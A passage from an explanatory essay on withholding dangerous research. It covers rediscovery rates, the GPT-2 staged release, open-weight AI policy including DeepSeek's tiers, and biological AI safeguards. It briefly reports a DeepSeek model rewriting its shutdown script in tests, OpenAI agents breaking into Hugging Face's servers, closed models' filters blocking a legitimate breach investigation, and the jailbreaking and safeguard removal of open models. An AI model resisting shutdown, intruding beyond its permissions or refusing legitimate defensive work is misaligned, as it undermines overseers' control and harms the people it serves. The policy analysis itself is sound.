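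These percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes one race, equally hostile teams and a single choice of safety level. But the model does show a problem for agreements to withhold research. Knowing that a rival is keeping quiet helps in an assurance game, whereas knowing how far the rival has got usually hurts in this race. Laboratories would ideally tell each other whether they are keeping the agreement without revealing their progress, but a promise not to publish a particular result reveals that the laboratory has it or expects to get it.

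Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. Merging lowers both the enmity between competitors and the number of them. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### How much time silence buys

Even perfect secrecy can achieve only a limited amount, because other researchers may make the same discovery independently. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the limit. The formula is a new illustrative model, not a published estimate.

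Suppose m other groups are working on the problem, and each has a probability p of finding and releasing the result in any given month. The chance that none of them does so in a month is (1 − p)^m. The average wait until one of them does is therefore:

expected delay = 1/(1 − (1 − p)^m) months

| Chance per group per month | One rival | Five rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 months | 20 months | 10 months |
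| 5% | 20 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

The averages make the delay look more secure than it is. If one rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of releasing the result, the average delay is 20 months, but the result is more likely than not to be out within 14.

The formula also shows that an agreement adds little delay unless nearly all the rivals join. If five of ten promise to withhold the result, the expected delay rises only from 2.5 months to 4.4. If nine promise, it rises to 20. The last few groups to join add most of the delay, and they are likely to be the ones that disagree most or have the most to gain.

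The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Ten weeks may be enough to fix a computer program but not to develop a vaccine. In AI, rediscovery may happen when a freely downloadable model catches up with a withheld one, so the useful delay lasts until then.

The chance p is likely to rise as tools improve, and it may jump if rivals learn that the result exists. Groups that use the same methods may also find the result at about the same time, so counting them as independent would overstate the number of chances.

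### What the software studies measured

Computer security is one of the few fields with data on rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines a private group's records of more than 200 exploits, programs that attack a software flaw, from 2002 to 2016. All of them used flaws for which no fix was public when the group found them. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical year, 0.87 per cent over 90 days, and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

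Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much more rediscovery. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of the 2,679 mostly serious flaws they studied in four widely used programs. The share ranged from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system, with the Chrome browser at 10.8 per cent. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Within three months, others had rediscovered 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, far above RAND's 90-day figure.

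The two studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private team had already found, and that team may have looked for different flaws and used different techniques. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the software's maker, and many of those people were searching the same programs with similar tools. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws, suggest that the difficulty of the search matters too. People rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one severity level down.

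Part of the gap may also come from the choice of statistic. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed its flaw, and judged that the risk of disclosure was roughly constant over time. Together, these imply that 13 to 14 per cent of flaws would be disclosed in a year, more than twice their headline rate, which is a median over years that varied a lot. They used only 127 exploits to estimate lifespans. Even the higher rate implies only about 3.5 per cent in 90 days, so most of the short-term difference remains.

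Both studies probably undercount rediscovery, because a spy or criminal who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. Record-keeping is also poor. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Studies can also overcount. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox after finding that some apparent rediscoveries were repeat reports from the same source.

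These rates measure how often anyone else found a flaw, so they correspond to the combined chance for all rivals in the delay formula, not to p for one group. Both studies also came out before language models could search for flaws, and the eleven reports of one online shop's flaw suggest that rediscovery may now be faster. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within recent months. They did not say that they had found the same ones, so this is evidence that rivals can reach similar abilities at similar times, but not a measured case of rediscovery.

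### Devices that change the payoffs

Two laboratories in an assurance game mainly need confidence that the other won't publish. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help, because each gains by publishing even if it is sure the other won't. Restraint then requires reducing the reward for publishing or penalizing it.

Preserving priority for a laboratory that holds back reduces its rival's reward for publishing alone. Suppose the laboratory that held back still gets half the credit. With C = 4 and H = 3, publishing alone now brings −1 instead of 1, so mutual silence becomes stable. Holding back when the rival publishes also brings −1, the same as publishing alongside it, so a laboratory never does worse by staying silent than by publishing. This arrangement needs a trusted record of who had what and when, and a profession that honours it. The Breit committee got both from a few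 journals in 1940. The arrangement fails when the reward is a product, a patent or a grant that goes to whoever is publicly first, or when a young researcher needs a job before the paper can appear.

An embargo, an agreement to wait until a set date, limits what researchers give up by waiting. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA was easier to accept because a meeting was only months away. The date has to leave time for something useful to happen, and all the known holders have to accept it. Outsiders can still break the embargo without knowing it exists. If each outside group has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any month, a three-month embargo has about an 86 per cent chance of lasting with one such group and a 21 per cent chance with ten.

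An embargo can also cause alarm without anyone leaking the result. In November 2026 Anthropic showed outside cryptographers and the US government its draft papers on an attack against an advanced encryption method. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers learned of the finding after a mid-month workshop. For days afterward, people speculated that AI companies had found a way to make modern cryptography useless. The attack turned out to be completely impractical. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, who complained that there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long". Some delay was reasonable because outside review takes time, but a short public statement about what the result did not threaten might have prevented much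 of the alarm.

Escrow means depositing the result with a third party, who releases it on an agreed date or under agreed conditions. The third party can certify priority and tell each laboratory whether its rival has made a deposit. But rivals have to trust the same third party, which may be impossible between hostile countries. The third party might also leak the results, and a collection of dangerous results would attract thieves. Escrow cannot stop a laboratory from publishing its own copy unless the laboratory has also deposited something it would lose by publishing, such as money.

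A joint editorial policy makes it pointless to take a refused paper to another journal, but only if nearly every important outlet applies similar rules. This makes the policy a weakest-link problem. Journals compete for striking papers just as laboratories compete to write them, and one journal that doesn't apply the rules can attract the papers the others refuse. Authors can also post a paper online without any journal.

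Funders can penalize publishing by withdrawing grants. With C = 4 and H = 3, a penalty worth more than 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because publishing alone no longer beats mutual silence. Only a penalty above 2 makes silence the better choice even when the rival publishes. A penalty between 1 and 2 therefore works only if laboratories trust each other to stay silent. The funder also has to find out about violations, and the researcher has to depend on its grants, so the threat does little to deter a company with its own money or a laboratory in another country.

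Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping its promise. This raises q, the chance a laboratory assigns to its rival's silence, which can be enough to sustain restraint in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if someone punishes the violations it reveals. It works best for activities that leave physical traces, such as ordering unusual materials or running a very large computing centre. A finished result may be a single file, and a rival hiding one looks much like one that never found it. An inspector would have to see the rival's work to tell the difference, and if the inspector reported what it showed, the other laboratory would learn how close the race was.

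## AI language models: from staged release to open weights

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a model called GPT-2 and said it would withhold the full version for the time being. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs, often in passable English.

In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such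 models.

### GPT-2 in four stages

Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the rest in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. This is called a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A research paper and sample texts |
| May | 355 million | A collection of GPT-2's output, for people building detectors |
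| 20 August | 774 million | A six-month report and a standard agreement for sharing models between laboratories |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Before a release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with a model of that size, whether anyone was misusing the versions already available, and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. It also gave the larger models to researchers at four American institutions before releasing them publicly. US officials had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012 but never managed to set one up. The task was much easier for OpenAI because it owned the models and had only four partners to vet.

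Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what they and these partners had learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the measured gain in credibility came between the two smaller versions, which made it hard to argue for holding back only the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

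OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company said it was not accurate enough to use alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from a machine, only about one flagged text in six would be machine-made.

By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence" of misuse. Some people on internet forums had discussed misusing the model, but they did not seem to have the skills or resources to do much with it. This was only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the model on their own machines, and a competent propagandist would have kept any misuse secret.

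### Replication before the full release

At least two attempts to reproduce the full GPT-2 model became public before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained his own version and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he changed his mind and explained why in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019). He still didn't think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he thought someone would eventually build a model that was. He believed the field needed a habit of caution before then, and that publishing his model would undermine it. His model also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

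On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied at Brown University, released one. They had adapted the published code of Grover, the fake-news model, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that anyone with a similar budget could do the same, and that researchers needed the model to build defences.

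Leahy followed something close to the principle of conformity, since he withheld his model although he still disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. Gokaslan and Cohen followed their own judgement, and their release was enough to make such a model public. OpenAI held its largest model back for another eleven weeks, but this mainly restricted access to its own copy.

### Precaution or publicity

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) that respectable but unsurprising research had become a media event. Hugh Zhang, writing in *The Gradient*, asked OpenAI to publish the model. He compared the model to Photoshop, which can fake photographs but did less damage than people might have feared because everybody knows about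 it. Withholding the model also prevented outsiders from checking claims about it.

It is hard to tell from the announcement alone whether OpenAI was worried or wanted publicity. Its later actions suggest real concern, because a company that only wanted attention had little reason to pay for misuse studies, publish a detector and then give the model away. The precaution was also a small burden, because it lasted only nine months and smaller versions were available throughout. The decision therefore looks defensible, even though GPT-2 did not produce the feared wave of fake news.

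The episode did have a lasting cost. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says that a model is too dangerous to release.

### Publication norms and hosted access

After GPT-2, AI researchers asked how they should handle similar results. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) split the decision to publish into what to release, when, and to whom, all of which OpenAI had varied with GPT-2. In a companion paper, *The Tension Between Openness and Prudence in AI Research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya traced much of the disagreement over publishing to different values and different beliefs about how bad misuse would be and how much of it withholding could prevent. For example, two researchers may be equally worried about misuse, but one may still want to publish because they think a determined attacker will get the tool anyway.

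The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies and research groups, spent about two years consulting on the subject. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers. It asked laboratory heads to look for those harms early in a project and to praise staff who found them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider them in peer review, with a separate review for the riskiest papers.

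These sensible habits resemble what Fink's committee had asked of biologists. They had the same weakness as the journal editors' statement after the anthrax letters, because authors could post a paper online without any conference's approval. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading conference, asked authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact. Writing one is useful because it makes authors think about that impact, but a worrying statement does not limit a paper's circulation.

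Commercial interest did more to change practice. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, through a programming interface. Under this arrangement, called structured access, customers' software sent requests to OpenAI's computers and got text back. OpenAI said it chose this because it needed revenue, few customers could run such a large model themselves, and it could cut off people who misused the service. Laboratories racing for credit are rewarded for publishing, but a company that sells access to a model earns more by withholding the weights.

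Hosting also gave OpenAI the evidence of misuse that the GPT-2 studies had lacked. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the cases it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. This suggests that the 2019 list of dangers was a poor guide to actual misuse.

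### Weights that anyone can download

Other groups chose to release their models openly. In 2020 Leahy, who had withheld his own copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Its members thought that safety researchers needed models whose inner workings they could examine. In February 2022 the group released a model with 20 billion parameters.

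In February 2023 Meta tried a middle course, giving the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Sharing weights with selected people is only as safe as the least careful recipient, and Meta had shared them with a large number of people. In July Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

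Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely.

People also routinely remove the safeguards built into open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the usual name for these altered versions. Some will be duplicates or small models of no interest to an attacker. But Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version with its safeguards removed.

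Users can also get past a model's safeguards through prompts, without altering the model. Mindgard took a week to get Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous material on weapons and terrorism. It reported its findings to Moonshot and received no reply. Hosted models have the same problem, and Garraghan says such tricks are now common and fairly easy, but a host can respond when it notices them.

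### Marginal risk

Almost any tool can do some harm, so the possibility of misuse alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools and information. For example, withholding a model because of something it can explain protects nobody if people can learn the same thing equally well from any library.

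They proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous:

1. Say who would do what harm, and how.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work against it.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked earlier studies of misuse against this list, most had skipped several steps. A study might show that a model can write a convincing phishing message but not examine whether difficulty in writing had been holding criminals back. (Email filters stop such messages whoever writes them.) Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research so far was not enough to establish how large the marginal risk was for most kinds of misuse. But they thought open image generators had clearly added to the harm from fake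 sexual pictures of real people, so the test does not always favour release.

The US government took the same approach in July 2024, when a presidential advisory agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risk grew.

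### When each release sets the standard for the next

The result of a marginal-risk test depends on what the new model is compared with. Developers usually compare it with the models already available, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Write R₀ for the expected harm before any of the releases, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the harm after each one. The marginal risk of release number k is Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁. Add these up over n releases and everything in the middle cancels:

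total added harm = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose a regulator would block any release that raised the expected harm by 10 per cent or more. Twelve successive models that each raised it by 5 per cent would all pass, and together they would raise it by 80 per cent without anyone having decided to accept an increase that large.

OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Two findings counted in favour of release. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold, and it was at most slightly more capable in biology than other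 open models, several of them Chinese.

This was careful work because it measured what a hostile user could make of the model, not just how the original behaved. The comparison with o3 was also tied to a threshold that did not depend on rivals. The comparison with other open models did depend on them, and would have been more permissive if somebody else had released a more dangerous model the month before.

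Comparing a new model with those already available is right for a single release decision, because refusing a thirteenth model does not remove the twelve already on people's computers. But Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to "somebody else will publish it" applies here too. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a set year, would stop the harm from building up unnoticed. It would need updating as defences improve, since repaired software and stockpiled vaccines reduce the harm a given model can do. An absolute limit on particular capabilities is simpler, provided that someone can measure them.

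### How far open models trail

The delay a company gains by withholding its weights depends on how quickly open models catch up, and estimates of that have varied considerably. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open models had matched the best closed ones on various tests after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and estimated the average lag at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months in December 2025.

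Those figures describe the models of 2025 and earlier. Moonshot says Kimi K3, its strongest open model in 2026, still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. According to CBS News, the company also claims that Kimi K3 outperformed two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A developer's claims about its own product deserve some caution, but a model could plausibly be months behind on average and still match the best at one kind of work.

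An average lag is therefore the wrong number to rely on for release decisions. An attacker needs only the one ability that matters for the attack, and open models may lag less in that ability than they do on average. The average can also understate the lag, because developers tend to train for well-known tests, and an open model that catches up on those may still be worse at long and messy tasks. A government would want to know the lag for each dangerous ability, measured with the safeguards removed.

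### The argument of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published a letter asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks", but said these models make advanced AI more widely available, let outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

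An incident that same month supported them. During a test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack using closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, which it could run on its own terms.

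This is the best concrete case for defenders' access, since it happened to a real company that had to respond quickly. Investigators have to handle malicious code, and a filter cannot determine their purpose from the code alone. Closed providers could partly solve this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a victim that has not applied cannot wait for approval. However, the case does not show that every new model has to be open. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough and would not refuse, and the open models it used were already available.

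Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic can cite its own experience. It found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have found out.

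Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to competing closed models. Each side's example is also weak evidence about other fields. Open models helped in responding to a break-in, where a defender can act within hours and repair the damage. Monitoring helped in biology, where the harm might be a pandemic and a defender with the same model would still need a vaccine. These differences are a fairly good reason to decide field by field, and in December a leading open developer proposed to do that.

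### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 with an open model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American ones. It seemed to have little interest in restraint. The documents released with version 3.2 of its model in December 2025 did not mention any safety testing, as Transformer pointed out at the time. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its strongest models. The source, aif.ru's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, relies on Russian retellings of the meeting, so his exact words are uncertain.

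On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". In it, the company says that it remains committed to open weights and that openness is not itself a risk. It says the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it at all. Approval to offer a model as an online service therefore no longer implies approval to publish its weights.

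Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models at the time. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) gives the fullest account in English of what follows from each result.

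| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

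The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. They draw on a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes five kinds of red line across the four areas and an analysis of where people will use a model, who might threaten harm with it, and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with the release if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

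Every candidate for open release must also be tested without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, since those filters are not released with the weights. A recent evaluation shows how much the filters can matter. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Concordia to examine its V4-Pro model and that the results came out on 25 November. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that was meant to shut it down. It did this in 12 per cent of cases with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

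Testing a model without its filters is still a milder test than the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss. A hostile user can also retrain the model, and testing the weights as DeepSeek publishes them would not reveal the effects of retraining. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the policy separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model that can deceive people but seldom tries differs from one that often does. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because whoever holds them can change the model's tendencies.

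### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement. It promises a statement with each future model on the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing the model, but it does not commit to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders will often have to trust the company that a margin exists. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the legal, policy, safety, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Some members will want the release to go ahead, but the policy requires the teams that test a model to be independent of those that release it, which should help if the company follows it.

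Comparing models by risk area is better than using a single score, because it can catch a model that is ordinary overall but outstanding at breaking into computers. The tiers still have the weakness of marginal risk. L1 means "weaker than what is already out", so whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model, more of DeepSeek's future models fall into the tier with the lightest checks. The upper boundary also moves, so a model that would be L3 today could be L2 next year because closed models have improved.

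The red lines do not depend on what rivals release, but DeepSeek runs the full red-line analysis only from L2 upward. If another company published a model that had crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could count as L1 and skip that analysis. The ordinary assessment might still stop it, since DeepSeek says it will not release anything with an unacceptable risk. Running the red-line analysis at every tier would be safer.

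It was also unclear in early December how firm the policy was. On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and based its report on copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek may have removed the document to correct it rather than to abandon the policy. Still, a company can withdraw its own voluntary policy overnight, which makes it easier to escape than a grant condition or a licence.

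### Whether one holdout is enough

Open weights fit the model of the unilateralist's curse closely, since no journal or later reviewer can block the release. DeepSeek is far from the only developer releasing them. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. American companies also release some open-weight models.

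Restraint by most developers would still delay the first release, though by less than restraint by all of them. Suppose seven developers will each reach some dangerous capability at a random, independent moment within a year. If all seven publish as soon as they reach it, the first release comes after a month and a half on average. If only two publish, the average wait is four months, and if only one does, it is six. These figures come from a deliberately simple calculation, which divides twelve months by one more than the number of developers who publish.

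How long restraint delays publication depends on who holds out. If it is the leader, the others' restraint achieves nothing, because they would have published later anyway. If it is the last of the seven, the average wait rises to ten and a half months. Laggards also learn from the weights and papers that others publish, so they may slow down when the leaders stop publishing.

A holdout does more damage when other developers have tied their own rules to what rivals do. Its release raises the reference for DeepSeek's first tier, which loosens DeepSeek's rules even if DeepSeek was holding back. American developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers have a reason to include such clauses, because a company that withholds what everybody can download gives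 something up and prevents little, but the clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

DeepSeek's third tier, by contrast, requires the most care when the company has matched something that others keep closed, which is roughly in line with the principle of conformity. But OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their weights closed for commercial reasons even if the models were harmless, so their doing so is weak evidence of danger. DeepSeek would learn much more if they explained which models they would withhold even at a loss, and why.

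A government could bind all the developers in its territory at once, and China might do so but has not decided. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech President Xi called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese officials routinely call for both, and Webster thinks they have not yet settled how to balance them. A Chinese rule would cover most of the strongest open developers, which DeepSeek cannot do alone. It would not cover companies in other countries, and the July letter shows how many American companies would oppose a similar rule at home.

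Developers are still releasing open models. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's policy appeared, the news site TechNode reported both the policy (*DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026) and a new open model from Alibaba. Nothing suggests that Alibaba's model was dangerous, but DeepSeek's rules could not have applied to it. If the model had beaten every other open model in one of the four risk areas, DeepSeek's own threshold would have risen that day.

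## Biological AI: withholding data, code and models

Unlike general language models, some AI models work only on biology and learn from protein and gene sequences instead of ordinary text. As with other models, developers can release the weights openly or offer access through a controlled service. They can also leave some data out of training, and the laboratories that produce new data can limit who receives it.

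### What the models do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order, or sequence, largely determines the chain's shape and function. Protein models learn patterns from huge collections of known proteins. They can then predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or propose a new sequence for a particular task. Scientists use these models to design antibodies and find targets for new drugs.

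A genome model learns from DNA, whose four chemical letters encode the instructions for making proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned by predicting the next letter in a sequence, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The model can estimate whether a change in a gene is likely to matter, and it can write new DNA. Genome models have also been used to design viruses (Ars Technica, *Large genome models used to design new viruses*, 2026). In one experiment, ScienceBlog reports, sixteen designs for viruses that attack bacteria worked, about 5.6 per cent of the total.

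Viruses of that kind do not infect people, but some biological models could be applied to viruses that do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. The tool could guide vaccine development, but someone could also misuse it to design a more dangerous variant.

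Unlike chatbots, biological models cannot refuse a dangerous request, because they have no representation of what the user intends, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. The review concludes that preventing misuse has to rely mostly on controls outside the model.

Training data is one place to apply restrictions, since a model tends to be good at what its data covers well. Data is also harder to obtain than the other ingredients, because measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory and trained staff, while anyone can rent computers and copy published code. The US policy of July 2026 leaves most computational design unrestricted, so for now developers mostly decide what to withhold.

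### Leaving data out

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data, but they excluded from that data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). They did this to reduce misuse, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*. The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked, and ScienceBlog reports that the model did poorly on the excluded viruses, and on some tasks no better than chance.

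EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, did something similar with its protein model ESM3, as the company's Nick Sofroniew explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The company first tested the model in-house on risk-related tasks, then asked outside experts whether it made harm more likely and whether the benefits of release outweighed that risk. For the published version, it removed millions of viral sequences and filtered out keywords related to pathogens.

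The model stayed useful for most purposes but got worse at some tasks involving viruses. Sofroniew acknowledged that this makes it less valuable to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. The people who lose most from excluding the sequences include those who would have to respond to an attack. The company has not ruled out including such sequences in future models.

The evidence so far suggests that such exclusions do not last once a model's weights are public, as CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns. They still limit what the published model can do without modification, which may be enough to stop someone with little expertise. A developer who thinks a capability is too dangerous for skilled users to have should not rely on exclusion alone.

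Other teams have considered the same risk and decided differently. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model for studying viruses, lists the restrictions on Evo and ESM3 but judges its own model to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* keeps human pathogens in its data and argues that its models analyse sequences rather than write new ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but each team assessed its own model, so a team that underestimates the danger has nobody to correct it.

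CSIS, a Washington think tank, says only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards of this kind. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports researchers' warning that developers often release new models without basic safety assessments. Most biological tools pose little risk and need no safeguards, so these statements are less alarming than they sound. The share of risky tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure.

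### A flaw in DNA screening

Most designs are harmless until someone turns them into physical material. Scientists usually order DNA from specialist companies, which check the customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. More than 40 of these companies belong to a consortium that sets common standards. In the United States, screening has relied on voluntary guidance. According to an NTI commentary, officials have now designed a system for federally funded science, but Congress has not yet covered everyone else.

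In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could get around these checks. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available design software to alter the sequences of known harmful proteins while trying to preserve their shape and possibly their function. They worked only on a computer and did not make the proteins. Two large DNA suppliers ran the sequences through their screening systems, which failed to detect them reliably.

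Microsoft's team treated this like a software flaw. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team consulted the company's security staff and brought in the suppliers and the makers of screening software. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix, asked whom they could safely tell, and the team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This rule is sensible when several groups may have the same result, because telling such people adds little to the number who could misuse it.

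The partners worked confidentially for ten months, and the suppliers adopted updated software before the public heard of the flaw. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that the updates greatly improved detection, especially of the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals.

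This was coordinated disclosure applied to biology. The conditions suited it because a fairly small number of companies could install the fix, and they wanted it. But the fix offers no protection where a supplier does not screen, and CSIS expects that screening against lists of known sequences will probably miss future AI designs.

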